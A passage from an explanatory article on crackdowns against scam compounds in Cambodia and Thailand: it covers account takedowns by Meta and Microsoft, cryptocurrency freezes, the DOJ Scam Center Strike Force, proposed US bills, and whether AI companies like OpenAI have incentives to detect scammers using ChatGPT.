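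Meta's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* (2026) says the company disabled more than 1.4 million Facebook and Instagram accounts, pages and groups as a result. Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts. Meta reported 63 arrests, while the US government counted seven in Thailand, possibly because Meta included arrests from related operations. Even Meta's figure works out to only about one arrest for every 22,000 accounts, pages and groups it disabled. An earlier operation, which Meta (2026) announced in March, led to 21 arrests and the closure of more than 150,000 accounts.

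The amounts frozen are also small compared with the losses. Companies froze over $3.8 million in cryptocurrency during Disruption Week, about one dollar for every 1,900 that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. Over a longer period, the Strike Force had restrained about $1.08 billion by late November 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force* page. That is about 15% of the losses reported for 2025. Restrained money is only frozen, however, and victims may wait a long time to get any of it back.

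The Strike Force can also combine measures, and a gang that loses its website, accounts and money in the same week has more to rebuild than one that loses only its access to ChatGPT. According to the Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Announces Seizure of Fake Cryptocurrency Investment Domain*, the Strike Force seized a fake investment site used by scammers at Tai Chang, the compound where Koorimannil worked, and technology companies disabled scammers' accounts.

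Members of Congress have proposed tougher laws, but the best-known bills would have changed little in the Poipet case. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced in the House in November 2025, would raise the penalties for using AI to commit fraud, but a gang boss in Cambodia who doesn't expect to be arrested has little reason to worry about a longer American sentence. The SCAM Act, a Senate bill, would make online platforms check who is buying advertisements. That could hinder a gang that finds its targets through social media, but it would not require a chatbot maker to look for scammers. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

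### Does helping scammers cost companies anything?

Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State University, told the Associated Press that "right now the cost of facilitating scamming is zero" in the United States. He argues that companies could identify much of the abuse, but that doing so costs money and nothing forces them to spend it.

Companies reply that they already spend money on the problem. Internet providers told the Associated Press that they can't read the traffic they carry, but that they respond to valid reports of abuse. OpenAI and Google pointed to their programmes against scammers.

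"Zero" is an exaggeration if it includes every cost. OpenAI pays investigators, and a story about ChatGPT helping criminals hurts its reputation. But Meinrath is right that these costs don't depend much on how many people lose their savings. If OpenAI had taken six months longer to find the Poipet accounts, more victims might have lost money, while the company would probably have paid no penalty and might have collected more in subscriptions.

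The internet providers' answer is also less useful to OpenAI, because OpenAI can read the chats. A law could make use of that access without making OpenAI guess which romantic messages are genuine. It could require AI companies to act on a credible tip within a few days, keep the evidence long enough for police or a trafficked worker to request it, and report how many accounts they banned and how long those accounts had been active. A company that had to pay for every scam it missed would have a stronger incentive to look for them, but it might also start refusing to translate for people in Cambodia, most of whom have nothing to do with the scam compounds.
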